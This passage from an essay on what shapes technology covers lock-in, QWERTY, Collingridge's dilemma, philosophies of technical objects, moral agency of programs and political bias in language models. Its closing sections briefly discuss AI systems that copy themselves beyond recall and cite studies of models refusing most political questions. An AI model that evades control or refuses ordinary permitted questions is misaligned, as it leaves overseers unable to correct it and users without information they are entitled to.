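Neither technology in this example is worse than the other. Whichever one wins, half of the later adopters get the one they prefer and half don't. Lock-in is therefore not always a mistake, though it can be with other numbers.

The technology most adopters prefer can lose through bad luck if a few people from the minority happen to adopt early. Suppose three adopters in five prefer A to B, and a lead of 5 adopters locks in the winner. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide to the mathematics, covers unequal groups like these using the formula for a gambler's chance of ruin, which gives B about a 12% chance of winning.

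A technology that starts well but improves slowly can also win, without any luck, over one that would eventually have been better. In another of Arthur's examples, all adopters have the same tastes. The first adopter of A gets a payoff of 10, which rises by 1 for every ten adoptions of A. The first adopter of B gets only 4, but that payoff rises by 3 for every ten adoptions of B. The payoffs would be equal after 30 adoptions of each, and after 100, B's would be 34 and A's only 20. But everyone chooses A, because the first person to choose B would always get only 4.

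Arthur thought a third situation was the most common in practice. People choose a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and the conditions change after they have built other things around it. His examples were FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s, and the American colour television system.

He also suggested that petrol might have beaten steam in the car market this way. Around 1900, dozens of makes of steam car were on sale. By his account, petrol gained its decisive lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better and large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to them. A 1970 NASA study concluded that a steam car engine could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more to fuel. This makes the suggestion plausible but doesn't establish it, because nobody put seventy years of expensive development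 into the steam car.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenge the assumptions behind these results. If buyers can see that B will be better once it is popular, they may choose it from the start. If a company owns B, it can pay the first few buyers to take it and recover the money from later ones. Arthur's model rules this out because he assumed nobody owned either technology or could set its price.

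Liebowitz and Margolis's evidence is the contest between two home video recorder formats. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling machines that used the rival VHS format, which could record for four hours, compared with Betamax's two. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that VHS won because buyers wanted to record a whole film or football match, whereas the online guide cites it as an inferior technology that locked in.

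The Betamax case supports them, but it fits Arthur's reasoning better than they acknowledge. The lead a product needs to lock in a market depends on how strongly buyers prefer one product, divided by how much value each extra user adds. Buyers cared a lot about recording time, and few households owned a recorder in 1977, so Sony's lead was too small. The objection about owners is also weaker when a technology has no owner. For example, no company could profit from persuading a country to drive on the other side of the road.

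### The typewriter keyboard

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous alleged case of an inferior technology winning. Christopher Sholes arranged it in the early 1870s to stop his machine's typebars from jamming, and the Remington company put it on sale. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that the layout survived long after jamming had stopped being a problem. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. In 1932 August Dvorak designed a layout that was supposed to be much faster, and David repeated a claim that a typist who retrained would recover the cost within ten days, but hardly anyone retrained. David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

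*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) re-examined the typing tests and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak. The main support for Dvorak was a 1944 US Navy trial, which reported improvements of as much as 75% among retrained typists, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*. But the two groups in the trial were not alike, and the Navy measured their progress differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first day with its last, but the QWERTY group's average over the first four days with its average over the last four, which left out much of the QWERTY group's early improvement. In 1956 a test by the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, found QWERTY at least as efficient, and later research found little or no advantage for Dvorak.

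On the evidence about speed, the critics clearly have the better case. Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that a choice can persist without having been a mistake. It may be harmless, like parting one's hair on the left, or people may regret it only because of something they learned later. A persistent choice shows a market failure only if somebody could have recognised the better option in time and had a feasible way to get it, or if switching today would be worth the cost. David's conclusion depends on that kind of failure, which the typing tests don't show.

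Whether QWERTY is worse than other layouts matters less for the question of direction than for economics. Even if it is as good as any other, a billion people use it today partly because typebars jammed in the 1870s, and nobody chose it for them. Economists who ask whether buyers made a mistake may also overlook people who buy nothing, such as residents without cars who lost their nearby shops.

### Collingridge's dilemma

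Lock-in becomes a political problem because people usually learn what a technology does while it is locking in. This is the central argument of David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). One of his examples is a British royal commission on the motor car, in the first decade of the twentieth century, which considered the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads their most serious problem. Dust was the problem the commissioners could see, and surfacing the roads solved it. There were no cities built around parking yet to show them, and by the time there were, millions of people lived in them.

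Control is therefore easy at first but becomes hard by the time people know what to control. In the worked example, when the leading technology is five adopters ahead, a subsidy of just over 0.5 is enough to win back people who prefer its rival and reopen the contest. But at that point there may be no visible reason to pay it.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that people could correct later, because he didn't expect better forecasting to solve this problem. In practice this means preferring technologies whose faults show up quickly, that come in small units and that take little time to build. It also means keeping alternatives available in case the preferred technology turns out worse than hoped. He criticised nuclear power partly because its stations were large and took many years to build.

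His remedy has a drawback, which the worked example also shows. If a government keeps 100 adopters evenly split between A and B, the next adopter gains 25 points from other people's choices, compared with 50 if all 100 had adopted one technology. A society that keeps its options open gives up some of the benefit of widespread use, and it can't know beforehand whether that will be worthwhile.

People sometimes recognise a technology's dangers early but still fail to control it. In 1925, two years after leaded petrol went on sale, American public-health scientists warned that it might slowly poison whole cities. Oil companies sold it for more than another half century because the firms that made it had more influence than the scientists. Late control is also sometimes easier than the dilemma suggests. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer,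 although refrigerators all over the world depended on them. Chemical companies could make substitutes, so households did not have to give up refrigeration.

### Competition between societies

All of these mechanisms could operate inside a single country, and in principle its government could overrule them by banning the locked-in technology and paying for the change. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe described a mechanism he called "military–economic adaptationism", which also constrains governments.

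Some technologies make a society much richer or stronger in war. A society that refuses them may lose territory or trade to one that accepts them, or its rulers may see the danger and decide to adopt them. Over time, most of the societies that remain influential will have adopted these technologies, along with the institutions needed to run them. This can happen even if most people in each of these societies would have preferred the old way of life.

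Japan is a good example. From the seventeenth century its rulers restricted gun-making, and the technology barely changed for about two hundred years, while few foreign powers threatened them. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan was building a modern army and navy. Feenberg used the Meiji reforms to ask whether imported technology undermines a culture. Dafoe's mechanism explains why the Meiji government thought it had to import the technology.

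Dafoe thought that determinists and constructivists could both be right under different conditions, and he did not claim that selection happens everywhere. The most important condition is scale. Someone who compares many societies over centuries will see selection, while someone who studies one bicycle factory for ten years will mostly see disputes between people. Selection also depends on strong competition and an advantage large enough to decide the outcome. It should be weak where a society is isolated, where rivals can make and verify agreements, or where the technology brings prestige but little power.

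This theory clearly improves on Ellul's account because it names a cause and implies cases in which that cause should be absent. It also leaves room for choice. Competition may have forced most industrial countries to build railways, but it didn't determine whether they chose public or private ownership, and both kinds survived. However, a supporter can explain away any refusal to adopt a technology by deciding afterwards that the technology had never been very powerful. A fair test has to judge the technology's advantage by something other than the refusal. People who say that no country can risk slowing down its work on AI are assuming that the advantage is large and that no agreement to slow down would hold.

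### Two technologies that countries held back

In June 1963, the same week that the airline Pan American took options on the Anglo-French Concorde, President Kennedy announced that the United States would develop its own supersonic airliner. The government later chose Boeing to build it. Competition had started the programme, as Dafoe's mechanism would predict, but Congress stopped funding it in March 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. In 1973 the aviation regulator banned civil supersonic flights over land.

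This refutes the simple claim that people will build whatever they can, because the country had the money, the engineers and two foreign rivals, and still stopped. It weakens Dafoe's argument much less, because the rivals gained so little. British Airways and Air France flew only 14 Concordes between them, from 1976 to 2003, and the Soviet Tupolev carried passengers for less than a year. Meanwhile Boeing sold large numbers of its slower 747, which could carry several times as many people. The United States gave up supersonic flight only where speed brought little advantage. Speed mattered much more for fighters, and the American air force kept its supersonic ones throughout. Nobody in Congress proposed giving them up while the Soviet Union had them.

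The airliner also shows one way out of Collingridge's dilemma. In 1964 the government flew supersonic aircraft over Oklahoma City several times a day for about six months. By the end, roughly a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the noise. Officials learned this using existing military aircraft, years before any airline had ordered a fleet or planned its routes around one. In June 2025, however, President Trump ordered the regulator to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land.

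The second case is editing human embryos, eggs or sperm, which makes changes that later generations can inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A survey published in 2020 by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

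He Jiankui's experiment showed that scientists could create gene-edited babies, so inability can't explain why others held back afterwards. No race followed, and China punished him even though it was competing with the United States in biotechnology. Governments also separated two uses of the same tool, which Ellul had thought people could not do. In late 2023, British and American regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease that changes a patient's blood cells but not the genes passed on to children, while the bans on editing embryos stayed in place.

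Yet the competitive pressure to edit embryos was also weak. Parents who carry a serious genetic disease can often avoid passing it on without editing, by having embryos tested and choosing an unaffected one. Traits such as intelligence depend on many genes, each with a tiny effect, so nobody knows how to improve them safely by editing. Even if somebody did, a government would have to wait about twenty years for the edited children to start work or join the army. A country that bans embryo editing therefore gives its rivals almost no advantage in the meantime.

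The pressure to allow embryo editing could grow. In 2025 the American company Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. If any company found an edit that plainly made children healthier, and one country allowed it, parents from countries that ban it could travel there. Their governments would then have to defend a ban that only some families obeyed.

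## Views that place technology between tool and living being

Explanations based on lock-in and military competition attribute a technology's direction to what people do to one another. Other writers look for part of the explanation in the artefacts themselves, in how their parts fit together or how one design grows out of another, and end up describing technology as something like half tool, half living being. The puzzle behind that description is old. According to Urbanomic's *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations*, stories of self-driving carriages and mechanical spy birds made people in China worry about uncontrollable destruction more than two thousand years ago, and Confucian and Daoist thinkers argued over whether clever machines fitted the way of nature.

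### Simondon's engines

In *Genesis of the Technical Object*, the first chapter of *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), Gilbert Simondon grouped machines by descent and inner organisation. He thought people misclassify machines when they go by purpose. A steam engine and a spring-driven motor, for example, both count as engines, but the spring motor works more like a crossbow.

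Simondon called a machine "abstract" when each part does a single job and any effect it has on the other parts is a nuisance. He compared the parts of an early car engine to people who take turns at a task without knowing one another. A machine becomes more "concrete" as its parts take on several jobs that support each other, a process he called concretization.

His main example is the cooling fins on an air-cooled engine. On the first engines, the fins only carried heat away from the cylinder head. On later ones, they also act as ribs that stop the head from bending under the pressure of the gas. This lets engineers make the head's walls thinner, and thinner walls lose heat faster.

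The diesel engine uses the heat of compression, which is a problem in a petrol engine, to light its fuel. A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air, which heats it, and if the mixture gets too hot it can explode instead of burning smoothly. This limits how far the engine can compress the mixture. A diesel engine compresses only air and injects the fuel at the last moment, so the hot air ignites it.

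Simondon thought changes like these make machines such as the engine less artificial and more like natural objects, which hold together without outside help. He also thought living things could become artificial, and gave the example of a greenhouse flower that gardeners have bred to produce only petals. It can't set seed, has lost its resistance to cold and drought, and depends on grafting.

Simondon rejected the conclusion that machines are alive. Technical objects only tend towards this kind of unity, he wrote, whereas living beings are "concrete to begin with". Even the best engine keeps traces of the separate parts its designers started from, and in most cases physical causes could not have produced it without people who had a purpose in mind. He criticised Wiener's cybernetics for assuming from the outset that organisms and self-regulating machines are the same. He also distrusted machines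 built to look lifelike, because an onlooker sees only their behaviour. He thought the only things that mattered were the exchanges of energy and information within a machine and between it and its surroundings.

Simondon therefore expected technology to develop in a particular direction, with each family of machines converging on a few types. He reasoned that people's needs vary endlessly, but parts fit together well in only a few ways. He thought this convergence had made mass production possible, rather than resulting from it. He granted that cost matters too, but thought technical demands usually matter more, above all in aviation, where engineers must avoid dead weight and unreliable parts.

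Car engines have not developed as Simondon's claim suggests. He ranked air cooling above water cooling because an air-cooled engine cools itself simply by running, while most water-cooled engines need a pump that can fail. Yet almost every car maker settled on water cooling. Porsche, one of the last to use air cooling, dropped it from the 911 in the late 1990s, partly because of limits on noise and exhaust. Simondon had warned that fashion makes cars a poor place to look for technical progress, but fashion does not explain a change made partly to meet exhaust limits. A more modest version of his claim still holds. Once the parts of a machine depend on one another, an engineer can't change one of them freely, so the existing design makes some next steps much easier than others.

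### Stiegler's third kind of being

The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler built on Simondon in *Technics and Time, 1* (1994). *A Summary of Bernard Stiegler, Technics and Time, 1* (Ross, 2020) explains that Stiegler called technical objects "inorganic organised beings" with a dynamic of their own that neither physics nor biology can explain. *Overcoming (hyper)modernity* (Gilmozzi) lists the three kinds of thing that result: the inorganic, the organic and the organised inorganic. A pebble is inorganic and a hand is organic. A stone hand axe is organised inorganic matter, as lifeless as the pebble but with a shape that preserves what earlier people had learned about cutting.

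Stiegler's argument for a third kind rests on memory. An animal inherits its genes and learns from its own experience, but most of what it learns dies with it. People leave some of what they learn in objects. A child who grows up among axes, ploughs and books can draw on the experience of people who lived before her. Stiegler called this way of handing down experience "epiphylogenesis". He described technics, his word for tools and techniques together, as life pursued "by means other than life".

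Stiegler took the idea that technical objects have their own dynamic partly from the anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, who distinguished technical tendencies from technical facts. People in many unconnected places have put handles on axes and slopes on roofs, because wood, stone and rain behave the same way everywhere. Leroi-Gourhan called such patterns tendencies and thought they did not belong to any particular culture. Technical facts are specific to a group, such as the way one village binds its axe heads. Stiegler also took from Simondon the idea that an inventor is less the author of technical change than its operator, who works out what existing objects and materials allow.

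Stiegler also denied that human beings came first and then invented tools, and archaeology gives him some support. The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old, while the oldest known fossil of the genus *Homo* is about 2.8 million years old. Human brains and hands probably evolved among creatures that already made tools.

Archaeology offers less support for the claim that tools have their own dynamic. Toolmakers used much the same basic hand axe design for over a million years. If stone tools had a tendency to develop, it had very little effect until the toolmakers themselves changed. Stiegler can accept this, since he thought people and tools developed together. But then the dynamic belongs to people and tools together, and crediting it to the tools alone is misleading.

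The American political theorist Jane Bennett went much further than Stiegler. *How the Other Half-Lives* reads her *Vibrant Matter* (2010) as treating all matter as living, inventive and free. The article objects that if everything is alive, nobody can recognise life by its difference from anything else. The hybrid view also depends on that difference, because saying that technology is partly like a living being is informative only if some things, such as pebbles, are not.

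### Technology as an evolving whole

W. Brian Arthur, the economist who modelled lock-in, later argued in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that Darwin's mechanism of small variations can't explain important new technologies. No engineer could have arrived at a jet engine by making slightly different piston engines and keeping the best. The jet engine's inventors combined existing technologies, such as compressors and turbines, to exploit a different physical effect. Those technologies had parts of their own, and the jet engine in turn became part of the airliner. Arthur called this process "combinatorial evolution".

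He and Wolfgang Polak had tried the idea out in a computer model published in 2006. Their program started with one very simple logic circuit and wired copies of it together at random. It kept any combination that met a need on a list the experimenters had written, and the circuits it kept became parts for later ones. Over about 250,000 steps, it produced circuits as complicated as one that adds two 8-bit numbers.

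A program that tried random circuits from scratch would have had no realistic chance of finding that adder:

- It has 16 inputs, each of which is 0 or 1, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible input patterns.
- It gives 9 digits of output for each pattern, so a full description of what it does takes 65,536 × 9 = 589,824 zeros and ones.
- There are therefore 2^589,824, or about 10^177,554, different things a circuit of this size could do, and only one of them is correct addition.

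The program arrived at complicated circuits through simpler ones that already met simpler needs. When the experimenters left those simpler needs off the list, the complicated circuits did not appear.

Arthur concluded that technology as a whole creates itself out of itself, much as a coral reef grows through the activity of small animals. The comparison does recognize people's role, since they correspond to the coral animals. But Arthur's computer model also depended on a list of needs that the program could not write. Outside the computer, those needs come from people. Existing technologies do create some of them, as cars create a need for garages, but only because people want cars. Arthur's experiment is good evidence that technology provides the building blocks for new technology, but it doesn't show that technology creates its own purposes.

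Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, took the comparison with life further in *What Technology Wants* (2010). In Cool Tools' *Big Systems*, he describes the book as looking at the world through the eyes of technology, "as if it were an autonomous system", and calls technology an extension of evolutionary life. He named the whole system, including laws, art and software as well as machines, "the technium". Nishio's *Technology becomes a living organism* groups him with Arthur because both compare technology with evolving organisms, and notes that Kelly personified technology on purpose. By "wants" Kelly meant tendencies, like a plant's tendency to grow towards light, rather than conscious wishes.

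In Kelly's account, three forces shape the technium. The structure of the physical world makes some inventions nearly inevitable, historical accidents decide many of the details, and human choice plays the role that natural selection plays in biology. This makes Kelly much less fatalistic than Ellul, who had also called technology an organism. Kelly thought people could do a great deal to decide what form a technology takes, but he doubted that they could block it permanently.

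Some of Kelly's evidence is simultaneous invention, which is open to the same doubts as when Heilbroner used it. His evidence about extinction is more original. He took a page of farm tools from a Montgomery Ward mail-order catalogue of the 1890s and found that somebody was still making every item on it. Kelly thought this showed how persistent technologies are. It also shows how little they resemble species, since a species ends when its last members die, but a blacksmith could make a plough from an old drawing even if no ploughs were left.

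### Action shared between people and things

Bruno Latour and Peter-Paul Verbeek also deny that artefacts are mere tools, but their views don't depend on comparing technology to living things. Latour was interested in who or what performs an action.

In *On Technical Mediation* (1994), Latour rejected both "guns kill people" and "people kill people". An angry man who wants only to hurt somebody may decide to kill once he has a gun in his hand. Latour argued that the combination of man and gun then acts, rather than either one alone, and that joining it changes both, since the man is now armed and the gun is no longer lying in a drawer. Bötticher, Seskir and Ruhland (2022), in *Introducing a Research Program for Quantum Humanities*, draw on Latour's colleague Michel Callon to reach a similar but more cautious view. They say technology has agency without being an actor, because its effect depends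 on what people take it to be, so someone who mistook the gun for a vase would use it quite differently.

Latour used the word "delegation" for the way people hand actions over to things, such as speed bumps. An engineer who replaces a sign outside a school with a speed bump gives drivers a selfish reason to slow down, protecting their suspension, in place of a moral one, protecting children. The bump keeps working at night, when the engineer is asleep and no police officer is around. *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology* names Latour, with Winner, as someone who challenged the whole opposition between instrumentalism and substantivism. His account doesn't require the bump to be even slightly alive, and a road crew still has to repair it.

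Latour's account describes causes well, but people usually want to know about causes so that they can act. A court can question only the man. A legislator wants to know how many of these quarrels would have ended in a black eye if there had been no gun in the drawer. To answer either of them, someone has to consider the man and the gun separately.

Verbeek focuses more on what people perceive. He starts from an example by the American philosopher Don Ihde, which *More than a tool* (Vacura, 2025) also uses. A dentist who runs a steel probe over a tooth feels the tooth at the probe's tip and hardly notices the handle in his fingers. The probe lets him feel tiny cracks but not the tooth's warmth. Verbeek argues that artefacts that change what people perceive also change what they have to decide.

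Verbeek's best-known case is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The picture shows the foetus as though it were separate from the woman carrying it. Doctors can also use the scan to measure the fluid at the back of the foetus's neck and estimate the chance of Down's syndrome, so the foetus becomes a possible patient and its parents have a decision to make. Even turning down the scan becomes a choice they may later have to defend. Verbeek concluded that moral agency is spread across people and artefacts.

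Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn disagreed in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?* (2011). They accepted that an artefact can affect how we should judge an action, but denied that a bridge, a word processor or a bomb is ever a moral agent or part of one. A scanner has no intentions and can't weigh reasons, however much it influences the parents.

Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers offered a compromise in 2009. They said an artefact changes a person's "action scheme", meaning the set of actions open to her and how attractive each is. The scanner adds some options and makes others harder to choose. People who alter others' action schemes then have a second-order responsibility for the choices they create, on top of responsibility for their own acts. Peterson and Spahn also discussed this view, but still concluded that artefacts are neutral tools with at most instrumental value.

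They were right about agency, but their conclusion about neutrality doesn't follow, as the barred benches show. Illies and Meijers keep what was useful in Verbeek's example, because on their account someone can ask the scanner's makers and the hospital why they put this decision in front of every couple. In *The Concrete Turn in Contemporary Philosophy of Technology*, Li Sanhu (2023) places Verbeek's school closer to instrumentalism than to substantivism. This seems correct, since the scanner in his example is still an instrument people use to see something.

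### Agents without minds

A scanner shows the same kind of picture however often doctors use it. Some programs change how they behave as they run, and for these Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defended a wider idea of agency in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They gave three criteria:

- **Interactivity:** the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus.
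- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Floridi and Sanders argued that a system meets their criteria for agency only at a given "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to record. One of their examples is a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the British researcher Donald Michie described in 1961. It had about 300 matchboxes, one for each position in the game, containing coloured beads that stood for possible moves. The operator drew a bead at random and played that move. After a win he added beads of the colours he had drawn, and after a loss he removed the drawn beads, so the machine gradually played better. An observer who watches only the games sees a player that learns, while one who looks in the boxes sees a fixed rule about beads. Floridi and Sanders thought both descriptions were correct and that the machine is an agent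 under the first.

They then called an agent a moral agent if it can do things that are morally good or bad, whether or not it has a mind. A search-and-rescue dog does good when it finds a buried child, though it knows nothing of morality. They distinguished being the source of an action from being responsible for it, so a program can be a source of harm without being blamed for it. They suggested modifying a harmful program, cutting it off from the network or deleting it.

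Deborah Johnson replied in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006). On the traditional account of action, a person has an internal state such as a belief or desire, part of which is an intention to act. This state causes her body to move, and the movement affects someone who can be helped or harmed. Johnson granted that computers meet most of these conditions, since they have internal states that cause outward behaviour, and that behaviour can hurt people. But she argued that computers are not moral agents because they have no intentions to act.

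Deborah Johnson distinguishes computer systems from rocks and trees because designers build them to respond to users in certain ways. A system carries its designers' purposes into situations they will never see. When somebody uses it, the designers' purposes, the user's purposes and the way the system works all affect the outcome. For this reason, Johnson calls it a "moral entity", something people should include in a moral judgement without treating it as a moral agent.

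Much of this disagreement is about the word "moral". Johnson could accept deleting a harmful program, and Floridi and Sanders could accept questioning the firm that wrote it. In practice, they differ mainly over where an investigator should look first. Johnson's account works better when the harm follows from what the designers intended, as with a program written to overcharge customers. It helps less with Wiener's draughts program, whose author could not have predicted which move it would play. There it makes sense to test the program first and ask about responsibility afterwards, and an investigator can do both without deciding whether the program is a moral agent.

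### Four marks of life

An agent in Floridi and Sanders's sense need not resemble an organism, so whether technology resembles life is a separate question. In *Liquid Metal Living Matter and the Construction of Artificial Life Systems*, Guo, Zhang and Liu (2025) list growth, development, metabolism, response to stimuli, heredity and variation as the basic activities of life. They also describe metals that are liquid at room temperature and can move by themselves, repair themselves and engulf other material somewhat as a cell does. These metals show that some lifelike behaviours can occur without the others, though imitating a few of them doesn't make a drop of metal alive.

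Four traits matter most for comparing artefacts with organisms. Self-maintenance means that a thing keeps itself in working order using energy and materials from its surroundings. Reproduction means that it makes more of its kind. Inherited variation under selection means that copies differ, pass on their differences and do better or worse because of them. Having its own goals means that a thing steers towards outcomes that nobody set for it. A thermostat is goal-directed but doesn't have its own goals, because people set its target temperature.

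| | Self-maintenance | Reproduction | Inherited variation under selection | Own goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hammer** | No | No: people make each one | Partly: makers copy and alter designs that sell | No |
| **Power grid** | Partly: it corrects small disturbances, but crews repair it | No: people build each one | Partly: engineers copy and alter designs | No: it holds a frequency that people set |
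| **Virus** | No: it has no metabolism | Yes, inside a host cell | Yes | No |
| **AI agent** | Partly: it can restart or repair some software, but people run the hardware | Partly: a computer can copy its files exactly | Partly: developers and users decide which versions last | Disputed: it pursues goals that people give it |

The electricity grid can often keep itself running when a power station fails. The turbines elsewhere begin to slow down, and automatic controls feed them more steam or water within seconds. If that isn't enough, relays cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied. But on 28 April 2025 the system collapsed across Spain and Portugal, and engineers had to restart it area by area, which took until the following morning. Nobody could restart an organism that had stopped so completely.

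The entries for reproduction depend on how much outside help is allowed. In *Is AI a tool or are you?*, the blogger Hilarius Bookbinder describes a talk whose speaker argued that birds' nests reproduce. A good nest shelters chicks that grow up to build similar nests, while a nest on a flood plain leaves no successors. Bookbinder thinks AI develops the same way, because users keep some systems and ignore others, and their feedback shapes the next generation. This is Butler's argument about selection with better examples. The objection to Butler, that people hold the plans for each new steam engine, also applies to hammers. It doesn't apply to a virus, which contains its own instructions, or to a trained AI model, whose file holds everything that distinguishes it from other models. But a virus still needs a cell to reproduce and a model needs a computer, and people control most computers.

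### Half of what?

The table is evidence against any single idea of "half alive". The virus and the power grid both fall between a hammer and a cat, but for almost opposite reasons. The virus reproduces and evolves without maintaining itself, while the grid partly maintains itself but doesn't reproduce. Averaging the marks would put them close together and hide this difference. Some things that are plainly alive also lack some of the marks. A mule, for example, usually can't reproduce.

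A deeper problem with the description "half tool, half living being" is that "tool" and "living being" answer different questions. "Tool" describes how somebody uses a thing, and "living being" describes what the thing does for itself, so an ox pulling a plough is fully both. Hilarius Bookbinder quotes Aristotle, who called a ship's rudder a lifeless tool and its lookout man a living one. Aristotle also called slaves living tools, and they were fully alive even though they were wrongly used as tools.

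The World Economic Forum's *This robot really blurs the lines between man and machine* (2018) describes a University of Tokyo robot made by growing living muscle on a 3D-printed skeleton with a joint. Electrodes made the muscle contract, and it worked for more than a week. The robot is part living tissue and part plastic, but it moves when the researchers switch on the current, so in terms of use it is entirely a tool. Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* asks whether people should judge an eloquent, metallic alien visitor by its abilities, its composition or its origin. These criteria can give different answers for the same thing, so calling something half tool and half living being is unclear unless the criterion is specified.

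Vacura ranks technologies by how independent they are of the user. A stick only extends the arm, and a lever redirects its force. A crane has its own engine, but every movement still follows the operator's will. The latest stage is neural networks, which are partly autonomous and produce outputs that people can't fully predict. These differences of degree are real and matter a great deal for control, and the phrase "between tool and living being" could be defended as describing a position on this scale. But the scale measures only how much a device does without its user, and a device could rank high on it while people still built, powered and repaired every part of it.

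The hybrid view is therefore more useful as a set of separate questions than as a halfway point between tool and living being. Each mark of life weakens a particular way of controlling an artefact. People can stop most machines by neglecting them, but not one that maintains itself. A manufacturer can recall a faulty car, but not something that has copied itself to unknown places. If selection favours versions that keep users hooked, a company may end up with such a version even though no designer asked for it. Good instructions are enough to control a system only if it has no other goals.

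The Chinese philosopher Liu Yongmou (2025), in *Technological Ethics*, doubts that any of this settles the dispute. He thinks people stop seeing technology as a tool and start seeing it as an independent entity because it has become too complicated for them to understand. In his view, no experiment can prove either position, and the real question is whether people can control technology. He says this depends on human choice, which involves will, courage and what people would give up. For example, someone who can't put down a smartphone has to decide how much fun to sacrifice.

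Complexity probably makes technology look more independent than it is, but people sometimes can't control a technology even when they want to. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a small program that copied itself from computer to computer. It had no intelligence or goals. It checked whether a machine already held a copy, but Morris had it copy itself anyway one time in seven, in case someone had set up the machine to give a false answer. That was far too often, and copies piled up until thousands of machines slowed to a halt. Morris wanted to stop the program, and a friend posted instructions, but much of the network was already down and the instructions reached most people too late.

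## Whether AI models carry politics

The way a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, describes a politician or a war can favour one side. Both of Winner's claims about artefacts can be applied to AI. Developers may settle political questions when they build a model, whether or not they mean to, and advanced AI may favour a particular kind of authority, whoever builds it. These claims need different evidence, because a slanted model might be cheap enough for anyone to run, and an even-handed one might be so expensive that only a giant company could build it.

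### Where values enter a language model

In *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum (2022) describes the design of any artefact, including an AI system, as "an accumulation of choices". If someone asks a chatbot whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, the answer depends partly on choices the chatbot's developers made long before.

Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. They choose which websites and languages to include, but nobody chooses most of the opinions in them. If the collection contains more articles for road charges than against them, the base model will tend to produce the arguments in favour. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that liberal-leaning English text may be one reason models lean left, and reports that English questions drew the most left-wing and libertarian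 answers.

Post-training is everything that developers do to the base model afterwards. They usually pay people to compare pairs of answers, then adjust the model towards the answers that these raters prefer. This can turn a small majority among the raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers. In theory, one standard form of the training multiplies the model's original odds of giving an answer by the raters' odds of preferring it, raised to a power that the developers choose. Suppose the base model supports and opposes road charges equally often, and 60% of raters prefer the supportive answer. The raters' odds are 3 to 2, or 1.5. If the developers set the power to 10, which they may do for reasons unrelated to road charges, the model's odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it supports road charges about 98% of the time.

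Developers also write down principles and train the model to follow them. The principles that the American company Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023 drew partly on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Even a mild principle, such as presenting both sides, requires someone to decide which questions have two sides.

Finally, developers decide what a model should refuse to answer. For *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked leading models to vote on Swiss referendums. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time when he gave it a short summary in German. He also cites an earlier finding that Google's Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. Even a refusal can have a political effect, since Bard's refusals left Russian speakers with less information about their president than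 English speakers could get.

### Do models reflect their makers?

In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East in late 2024. They asked each model to describe a politically relevant person, such as Edward Snowden, who leaked American intelligence secrets. In a new conversation, they showed the same model the description it had written and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how positively the text portrayed the person. They repeated this for 3,991 people, in each of the United Nations' six official languages that the model supported. They used this method instead of asking the models for opinions because answers to opinion questions change with the wording.

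The results varied with the language of the questions. Those in Russian produced descriptions more critical of the West, while those in English, French and Spanish produced relatively favourable descriptions of people associated with human rights, equality and the environment.

The results also varied with the developer. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably. Chinese models answering in Chinese, with some exceptions, described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini gave more favourable descriptions of people with progressive causes, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave more favourable descriptions of people associated with national sovereignty. Buyl and colleagues also found that the models from OpenAI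 and Anthropic resembled Grok, which is surprising given the companies' reputations.

Each model graded its own writing, so a high score could reflect lenient grading rather than favourable writing. The effects of language and developer are also hard to separate. The Russian model YandexGPT, for example, supports only Russian and English, so Russian texts may have influenced it more than any decision by its developer. The researchers did not try to identify causes, because most companies reveal too little about how they build their models.

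Barmettler used Swiss politics to test the claim about creators and found no support for it. He gave 66 models the questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views, and compared the models' answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All the models fell within a narrow area to the left of the average member, and a model's country of origin did not predict its position.

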